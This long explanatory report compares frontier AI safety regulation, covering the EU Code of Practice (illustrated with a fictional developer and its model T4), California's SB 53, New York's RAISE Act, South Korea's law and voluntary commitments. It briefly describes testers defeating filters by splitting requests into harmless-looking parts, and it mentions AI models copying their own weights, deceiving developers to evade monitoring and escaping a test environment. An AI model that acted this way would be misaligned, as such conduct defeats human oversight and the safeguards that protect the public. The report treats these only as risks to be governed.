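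Each risk must be acceptable, and so must the overall risk. A model that slightly raised the chance of several different disasters could pass every separate assessment and still be too dangerous.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with the problem. It must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and decision. The same applies if the company can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

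T4 fails its first full assessment. On 6 September, testers get past its filter within an hour by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts. The framework allows a tier 2 model only if its filters work, so Tarnfield judges the risk unacceptable and postpones the release planned for mid-September.

### Safety and security measures

Safeguards must suit the risk and the way the company releases the model, and they must withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code gives examples but does not require any of them. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or open access gradually, starting with vetted users.

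Tarnfield trains T4 to recognise a forbidden request that has been split into parts, adds a second filter that checks whole conversations, and verifies the identity of customers who want to use T4 for security work. It must then test whether these measures work, including against attackers who have time to adapt. In the second assessment, the best testers need nine days to get past the filters, but account monitoring detects them on the second day. Tarnfield decides the risk is now acceptable.

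Security measures protect the weights from theft. Since Article 55 doesn't name the attackers, the Code requires the company to write a "Security Goal" listing those it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, including AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company's systems, and outside groups that do not work for a state. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with their own attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

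The description does not cover a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more. But the goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and Tarnfield would have trouble arguing that no government would want T4.

An appendix lists the measures to take, including a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and isolated environments for running models. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and it can phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable.

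The security commitment ends once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also doesn't cover a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. If a rival published the weights of a stronger model than T4, Tarnfield would have no further obligations under this commitment. But Article 55 has no such exemption, so Tarnfield would still need to persuade the AI Office that its protection was adequate.

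### The model report

The model report brings all this work together. Tarnfield must give it to the AI Office by the time it releases T4, on Monday 4 October 2027. Tarnfield can remove material only where national security law requires it, not to protect commercial secrets.

The central part of the report is a detailed argument, including safety margins, that the remaining risks are acceptable. Tarnfield must also list the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. It names two: a result of 15 or more on the simulated networks, and the publication of a reliable way around its filters. The AI Office can later check whether either has occurred. The company must also say how it decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

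Most of the remaining pages contain evidence. Tarnfield describes the model, its training, how it expects people to use it, and how it wants the model to behave, including the model's standing instructions. It reports the results of every relevant evaluation and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. For each evaluation, it attaches at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs, chosen at random so that the company can't pick the reassuring ones. It also includes reports by outside evaluators where confidentiality allows. The company outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months and describes any discovery that affects risk more widely, such as a much cheaper way to train capable models.

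The report does not need the AI Office's approval, and Tarnfield can release T4 without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days after release, provided that it sends a shorter one without delay. The shorter report covers the reasons for releasing the model and any changes to the wider risk picture. Tarnfield could therefore release T4 on 4 October and send the evaluation results on 25 October, after three weeks of public use.

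Companies also have considerable freedom in how they present their evidence. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 GovAI report by Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues, found that evaluations are hard to compare between companies because methods, baselines and formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much help a model gives, and thresholds that each lead to a specified response. Most of this would apply to cyber risk too. If one company reports 13 networks out of 50 and another reports "moderate", the AI Office can't tell which model is more dangerous.

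### An update, and a smaller model

In December 2027 Tarnfield develops a feature that lets T4 run several copies of itself on one task. The company must update the model report whenever it has reason to believe that its argument for releasing the model no longer holds. New tools, more computing power per task, new kinds of use, an incident or a better testing method can all provide such a reason. If the company itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get it.

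With the new feature, T4 breaks into 17 of the 50 networks. That is below tier 3, but it is past the margin and meets one of the conditions Tarnfield listed in October. The company therefore applies its tier 3 rule and offers the feature only to vetted security firms, while ordinary customers keep the old version. Management confirms the updated report on Friday 14 January 2028, and the feature goes live on Monday 17 January. The AI Office must receive the update within five business days of confirmation, by 21 January, so it may again arrive after the product has reached customers.

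A company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, so an update would have been due by early April even if nothing had gone wrong. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

Tarnfield also wants to sell T4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version. Repeating the whole process for a weaker model would cost a lot and reveal little, so the Code has lighter rules for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. T4 can serve as the reference because Tarnfield has put it through a full assessment, judged its risks acceptable, and given the AI Office the report. The company must also know the reference model well, which it can assume for its own models but rarely for a rival's. Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as references without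 a full assessment if there is no other reason to think them unsafe.

Tarnfield compares the two models separately for each risk. T4 Mini qualifies on cyber offence if Tarnfield foresees no materially different scenario, if T4 Mini scores no higher than T4 on quick tests of general and cyber ability, and if no known difference between them would materially increase the risk. Small gains in ability don't disqualify T4 Mini if they leave the risk unchanged. But if Tarnfield sold T4 Mini without T4's identity checks, it would probably fail the comparison, however low its scores.

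If T4 Mini qualifies for every risk, Tarnfield does not have to bring in outside evaluators, give researchers free access, or update the report every six months. It still has to identify the risks and submit a report that justifies the comparison. If T4 later loses its status as a safe reference, Tarnfield has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped for T4 Mini.

### Responsibility inside the company

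Somebody at Tarnfield has to be able to say that T4 is not ready, and that is hard for an executive whose bonus depends on the release. The Code therefore distinguishes four responsibilities. The company can satisfy this measure by assigning them as follows:

- A committee of the board *oversees* how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research and products *own* the risk, because their work creates it. They also manage the response to incidents.
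- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, *supports and monitors* the work, including the risk assessments. This person must not also run research or products.
- A head of internal audit or someone similar gives the board *assurance* that the process is adequate, with help from outside where appropriate.

A company can divide the work differently if its structure requires it, but it is no longer presumed to have met the measure. The Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, so the head of research at Tarnfield could win an argument about T4. The company would have to describe in the model report how it reached its decision.

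The people with these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff who feel able to raise concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. These are examples rather than pass-or-fail criteria. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, focuses on the four responsibilities because they are the part of this commitment that most needs clarifying.

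The Code relaxes some requirements for small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger. A single board member can take on the oversight, and a periodic board review can replace the internal audit. These firms can also put less detail in their model reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluators and researchers' access. The tests, tiers and incident deadlines still apply to them in full. That is reasonable, since a model with T4's abilities would be just as dangerous if a small firm had built it.

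### When something goes wrong

The Code turns the "without undue delay" of Article 55 into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
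| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. The company must look for incidents itself in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must tell customers and users how to report them.

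A company has five times as long to report a death as to report a severely damaged power grid, probably because a regulator can still do something about an attack that is spreading. The deadlines have already mattered in practice. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the escape of its models from a test environment in July 2026.

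On Monday 6 March 2028, Tarnfield's monitoring team finds that criminals have stolen the login of a vetted security firm and used T4's new feature to break into a water company. They copied customer records and shut down the company's billing system for two days, but the water kept running. Because the disruption was not irreversible, the two-day deadline probably doesn't apply. The break-in is still a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due on Saturday 11 March. This deadline is in calendar days, although the Code uses business days for most other documents. If the theft of customer records also broke laws that protect fundamental rights, Tarnfield has until 21 March to report that, but it makes sense to put everything in one report.

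The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, Tarnfield's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. If Tarnfield doesn't know something yet, it says so. Companies can use a template that the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

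Tarnfield sends its report on Friday 10 March. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, so the next update is due by 7 April. On 2 May it finishes its corrections, having cut off the stolen account, required a physical security key for each vetted user and reassessed the risk. The final report is due within 60 days, by 1 July. That report must add an analysis of the root cause, including what the criminals typed, what T4 produced and which safeguards failed, as well as any pattern in the monitoring data, such as earlier attempts that came close.

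Tarnfield also has to revisit earlier steps after the incident. It must update the model report if the break-in undermines its argument that the risk was acceptable, which it surely does. It may also have to review the framework early, because the tier 3 rule relied on vetted customers keeping their accounts safe. Programmes that give trusted users extra access are a weak point in practice too. GovAI found that developers assess them less consistently than ordinary public release, and made them the first of its five priorities for biological risk.

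### Records and publication

The last commitment covers record-keeping and public disclosure. Tarnfield must keep detailed descriptions of T4's design, its evaluations, its safety measures and, as far as the company knows, the products that use the model. It must keep these for at least ten years after release, and incident records for at least five years. It must also keep track of its main decisions about risk and its reasons for choosing particular methods, but it doesn't have to collect this information in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

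The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office, which receives the full documents. A company must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Tarnfield publishes a short summary in October 2027 because the water company and the firms that build products on T4 can't protect themselves against abilities they don't know about. It does so even though a company could argue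 that publication is never necessary when the AI Office already has the full documents. The summary states that T4 is in tier 2 and describes the safeguards in general terms, but leaves out how the filters work and how the testers got past the first version.

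## The case for published self-written frameworks, and the laws of California, New York and South Korea

California and New York rely mainly on publication, whereas the EU's Code of Practice relies on reports to a regulator. A large developer must write its own safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it, while state officials receive only a few confidential reports. Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for models.

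### The argument for disclosure

Supporters of self-written frameworks argue that the science changes faster than legislation can. A bill can take a year to pass and another year to amend, and in that time attackers may learn to defeat a safeguard that looked sound when the legislature voted. If the statute had prescribed that safeguard, every developer would still have to maintain it, even one that had found something better. A developer that writes its own framework can replace the safeguard within days. It also knows things about its model that no legislator does, such as what went into the training data and where earlier versions failed.

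The EU's Code also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, but it prescribes the process in detail, down to the number of sample outputs in a model report. Advocates of the lighter model think it is too early to prescribe even the process. They would let developers try different methods in public, so that researchers and officials can see which ones work before any become compulsory. The California legislature took this view in the opening findings of its 2025 statute, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. It called for a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and accepted that legislation for smaller companies may be needed later.

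Leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature said it needed a law because not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. SB 53 also makes it harder for a company to weaken its promises quietly, because the company must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, described this approach as "trust, but verify", a phrase from the governor's expert working group.

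### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators amended SB 53 to remove independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

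The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

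Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines in deaths and dollars. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
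- carry out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

SB 53 covers a much narrower range of risks than the EU's definition of systemic risk. Under the EU rules, Tarnfield, the fictional developer, had to assess the risk that criminals would use its model T4 to break into a water company. Under SB 53 that risk might not count, however much damage the criminals did, because they would be directing the attack themselves. It would count if they gave T4 a target and left it to work unsupervised. SB 53's list also omits large-scale manipulation of the public.

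A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten matters. Six resemble steps in the EU Code: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the review of both before release or extensive internal use, outside assessment, incident response, and internal governance. The other four are how the developer protects unreleased weights, draws on national and international standards, decides when to update the framework, and manages the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

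The statute sets no minimum for any of the ten. For example, a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the statute doesn't define how much outside evaluation is enough. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither state requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing a developer must do to comply.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic product details, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all of this in the "system card" that many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade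 secrets and material that affects security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

Some risk arises when a company uses a model internally, for instance to help with its own research. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

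The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days from discovering one, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
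- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In California, only deception can trigger a report before any harm has occurred. If thieves copied T4's weights but had not yet used them, Tarnfield would have to tell the AI Office within five days under the EU Code, but would not have to report the theft in California.

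SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

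But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow eligibility.

Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds are failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. The last ground makes a company's promises legally binding. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores the transparency report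 requirement. Even for large developers, the fines are small compared with those under the EU's AI Act, where a company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million.

### The first year in California

The Act has so far produced little public evidence of how well it works. Cal OES takes incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk through a portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but these documents are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 2027. The public can read what companies themselves publish, such as the framework for SB 53 that Anthropic issued in December 2025.

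The most prominent investigation may not depend on SB 53. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal inquiry into an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng (2026) reported the next day in *Rob Bonta* that the attorney general's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

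SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Wiener considers Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake. The gap is unsurprising because the law's definitions will usually exclude a break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion. In the EU, by contrast, OpenAI told the AI Office when its models escaped from a test environment in July. The subpoena shows that California is willing to investigate a leading developer, but not that SB 53 gave it the means to do so.

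In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the Act will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since followed it closely, and Illinois has enacted its own law on frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

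### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

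The rewritten Act copies, mostly word for word, California's computation and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk, its ten framework topics and its transparency reports. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that negotiators dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines. As of December 2026, developers are preparing for the Act but have no duties under it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

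The text published by the New York State Senate still differs from California's in several ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Link to the state | None specified | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred |
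| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes, for certain safety staff | No |
| Registration | No | Large developers file details of owners and contacts at least every two years |
| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

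New York's rule-making power may prove the most important difference between its law and California's. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will share its costs. The office can add reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature. It could require developers to hand over information after an incident or to send it their frameworks. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting in January 2027. New York's office could use its power to require more disclosure, but it is unclear whether it could also tell developers which safeguards to use.

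### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI much more widely than California's or New York's, and only Article 32 resembles them. That article applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a presidential decree specifies. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as in California, but adds further criteria that a system must also meet.

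The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, and must have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It submits the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This is closer to Article 55 of the AI Act than to SB 53, because the company must manage the risk, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish a plan for managing it and follow that plan. Article 32 does not require the company to publish a framework.

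South Korea's penalties are far lighter than the EU's. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation of Article 32, but the company faces a fine only if it disobeys the order, and the maximum is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. As of December 2026, the duties bind developers but carry almost no financial penalty. A large developer probably has more reason to worry about its reputation or its relations with the ministry than about the fine.

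### Weak frameworks

The main objection to the American laws is that a company can write a weak framework and lawfully follow it. Suppose Tarnfield set its danger threshold for cyberattacks at breaking into all 50 of its simulated networks, and promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards" for a model that did this. T4 broke into only 13, which is below the threshold, so Tarnfield could release it without any filters, publish a report saying so, and comply fully with SB 53.

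The penalty for breaking one's own framework could encourage vagueness, because a cautious lawyer would advise companies to promise less. If a company promises nine named tests and skips one, the attorney general has a simple case against it, but if it promises only "suitable testing", the attorney general has to argue about what that means.

Defenders of disclosure reply that such a company's carelessness would be public. Tarnfield's rivals publish their frameworks too, and a journalist could point out that theirs require safeguards much earlier. Business customers and insurers could ask why. If Tarnfield weakened its framework just before a release, it would have to explain the change within 30 days. The attorney general could not sue it for choosing a high threshold, but could sue it for misleading people about the danger, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

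Lawsuits may be a more serious threat to Tarnfield than the $1 million penalty. If T4 contributed to a disaster, victims suing for negligence could compare Tarnfield's framework with its competitors' as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it expressly preserves their rights and remedies under other laws. Legislators could also use published frameworks as evidence. If several companies wrote frameworks like Tarnfield's, the case for requiring specific safeguards by law would be much stronger than it was in 2025.

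The strength of this reply depends on whether outsiders can tell a weak framework from a strong one. Readers learn little from a threshold of 50 networks unless they know how hard the networks are to enter, and a company can redact such details if publishing them would endanger security. Victims can sue for negligence only after they have been hurt, and they would have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. Customers may not care much about a risk that falls on strangers. Publication is therefore likely to influence a company that values its reputation and expects to be sued, but to have much less effect on one that is short of money and trying to catch up.

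New York's text may help a little because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter. That would give the attorney general a better argument against a vague framework, though not against one that is specific but lax.

### Congress and the dispute over state laws

Several federal proposals from 2026 would go beyond disclosure, but they would also override (pre-empt) some or all state AI laws. Earlier attempts at pre-emption had offered the states little in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a single national rule still requires Congress to act.

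Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft, known as the Great American AI Act, is 269 pages long. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California and New York had both given up on requiring audits. The federal audits would partly answer the objection about weak frameworks, depending on the standards the auditors used. But House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

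The House also has a numbered bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thinks it could become the first comprehensive federal framework to oversee the most advanced models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft in September. That draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care) and would let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws.

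Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than what Congress was already considering, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

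Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer releases the same model in all 50 states and cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. They add that the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories needed to judge the gravest risks, while a state emergency office does not. Opponents reply that Congress has not acted, so a freeze would suspend working state laws in exchange for federal rules that might be weaker or arrive late. The effect of pre-emption therefore depends largely on what Congress offers in return. A national law with audits and a power to stop a release would protect people in California better than SB 53 does, while a freeze without federal rules would leave them with less protection than they have now.

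SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow federal incident-reporting requirements instead of California's, if the federal ones are at least as strict. The Act also overrides any rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, which suggests that its drafters saw the appeal of uniform rules within the state.

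## The case for voluntary commitments and technical standards

Voluntary commitments and technical standards are appealing partly because they can apply across borders. No legislature can pass a law for the whole world, and a developer that dislikes facing 50 sets of state rules will also dislike facing a different set in each country. Companies make voluntary commitments to governments or the public, while committees of experts write technical standards that any company may adopt. Neither is binding until a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

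### Why some prefer soft rules

Supporters of soft rules agree with the premise of California's law that nobody yet knows how to manage these risks well. Even companies that sign the EU's Code accept, in a recital that the Future of Life Institute reprints, that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". But unlike California, supporters of soft rules doubt that the law should punish a company even for breaking its own promises, because fear of a penalty affects what companies write down. Without that threat, Tarnfield could announce nine specific tests and later report that three had proved useless.

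Civil aviation has a voluntary system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return. The industry has learned a great deal from these reports. But the system supplements compulsory safety rules and accident reporting, so it is a better argument for adding voluntary reporting to legal requirements than for replacing them.

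Another argument is that binding rules cost small firms proportionally more. If writing model reports, finding outside evaluators and answering regulators takes 20 full-time staff, that is 1 percent of Tarnfield's workforce but 20 percent of a 100-person start-up's. Large firms can afford such duties and may even welcome them as an obstacle to smaller rivals. This argument is stronger against rules that cover small developers than against Article 55. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and the Code gives smaller firms some relief.

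Strict rules may also delay or prevent releases. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from EU users, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. But the dispute mainly concerned data protection, and the AI Act's duties on models did not yet apply. The case is evidence that legal uncertainty can keep a model out of Europe, but only weak evidence that risk-management duties would do so.

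Probably the strongest argument is that an international standard can be used across borders, so a developer can do the compliance work once. A Brazilian bank can require its AI supplier to follow the standard without waiting for the Brazilian legislature, and a Japanese hospital can require the same one. Governments can also use it in regulation, and World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base their technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards where these exist.

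A company that falls behind its competitors can still abandon a voluntary commitment. Supporters answer that companies care about their reputations, and that a joint commitment is easier to keep because each company knows its rivals have made it too.

### The objections to the EU Code

Companies fought over the EU Code as if it were a law, although it is voluntary. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's lobby register, contains their fullest list of complaints and attacks the Code's second draft. It argues that the drafters were reviving ideas that legislators had debated and rejected, that compulsory third-party assessment would expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks, and that reports every six months would take essential staff away from their main work. It also argues that numerical performance indicators would give companies perverse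 incentives and distract them from safety.

The final Code addressed some of these complaints by limiting what companies must publish and allowing exceptions to outside evaluation. It kept the six-monthly updates, but only for a company's most capable models. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, still called it "a disproportionate burden on AI providers" on the day it was published. The chief executives of leading European companies had asked that month for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

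Meta refused to sign the Code. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan named no particular measure, but one candidate is the requirement that signatories normally bring in outside evaluators, whom Article 55 of the Act does not mention. Another is free access for independent researchers, which Article 55 also does not mention.

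The European Commission replies that the Code creates no obligations and only describes one way of meeting those already in the Act. That is legally correct, since a company that thinks a measure goes too far can prove compliance by other means. In practice companies have less choice, because the Commission suggests that non-signatories such as Meta compare their measures with the Code's, which makes the Code the benchmark for them too.

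The chairs defended the safety chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards, while acknowledging difficult trade-offs. The Code gives companies more flexibility than critics suggest when they complain that it freezes methods. One recital recognises that a company may achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, and that such innovations merit consideration for wider use. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version and may withdraw at any time.

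### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The first list, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were on both lists. Signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code consistently.

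Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Google signed everything but warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Both companies complained about copyright, which has nothing to do with systemic risk, so companies' hostility to the Code as a whole is a poor guide to what they think of the safety chapter.

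Meta and the leading Chinese developers remain outside. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the Act would depend on whether it published the model's weights. That is true of the documentation duties in the lower tier, but if Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it almost certainly belongs in the upper tier, where publishing the weights brings no exemption.

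### The Seoul commitments

The main trial of purely voluntary promises began on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments hosted in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

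Each company promised to:

- assess the severe risks of its most advanced models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
- explain how it would stay below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one;
- assign responsibility for this work and pay for it properly;
- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, except where that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit;
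- explain how outsiders took part in the process, if they did.

Each company committed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below its threshold. Each also committed to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published frameworks. xAI had published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. There were also disputes about what the commitments required. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's properties and test results, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, while Google said it was fulfilling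 them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, and nobody was responsible for resolving the dispute.

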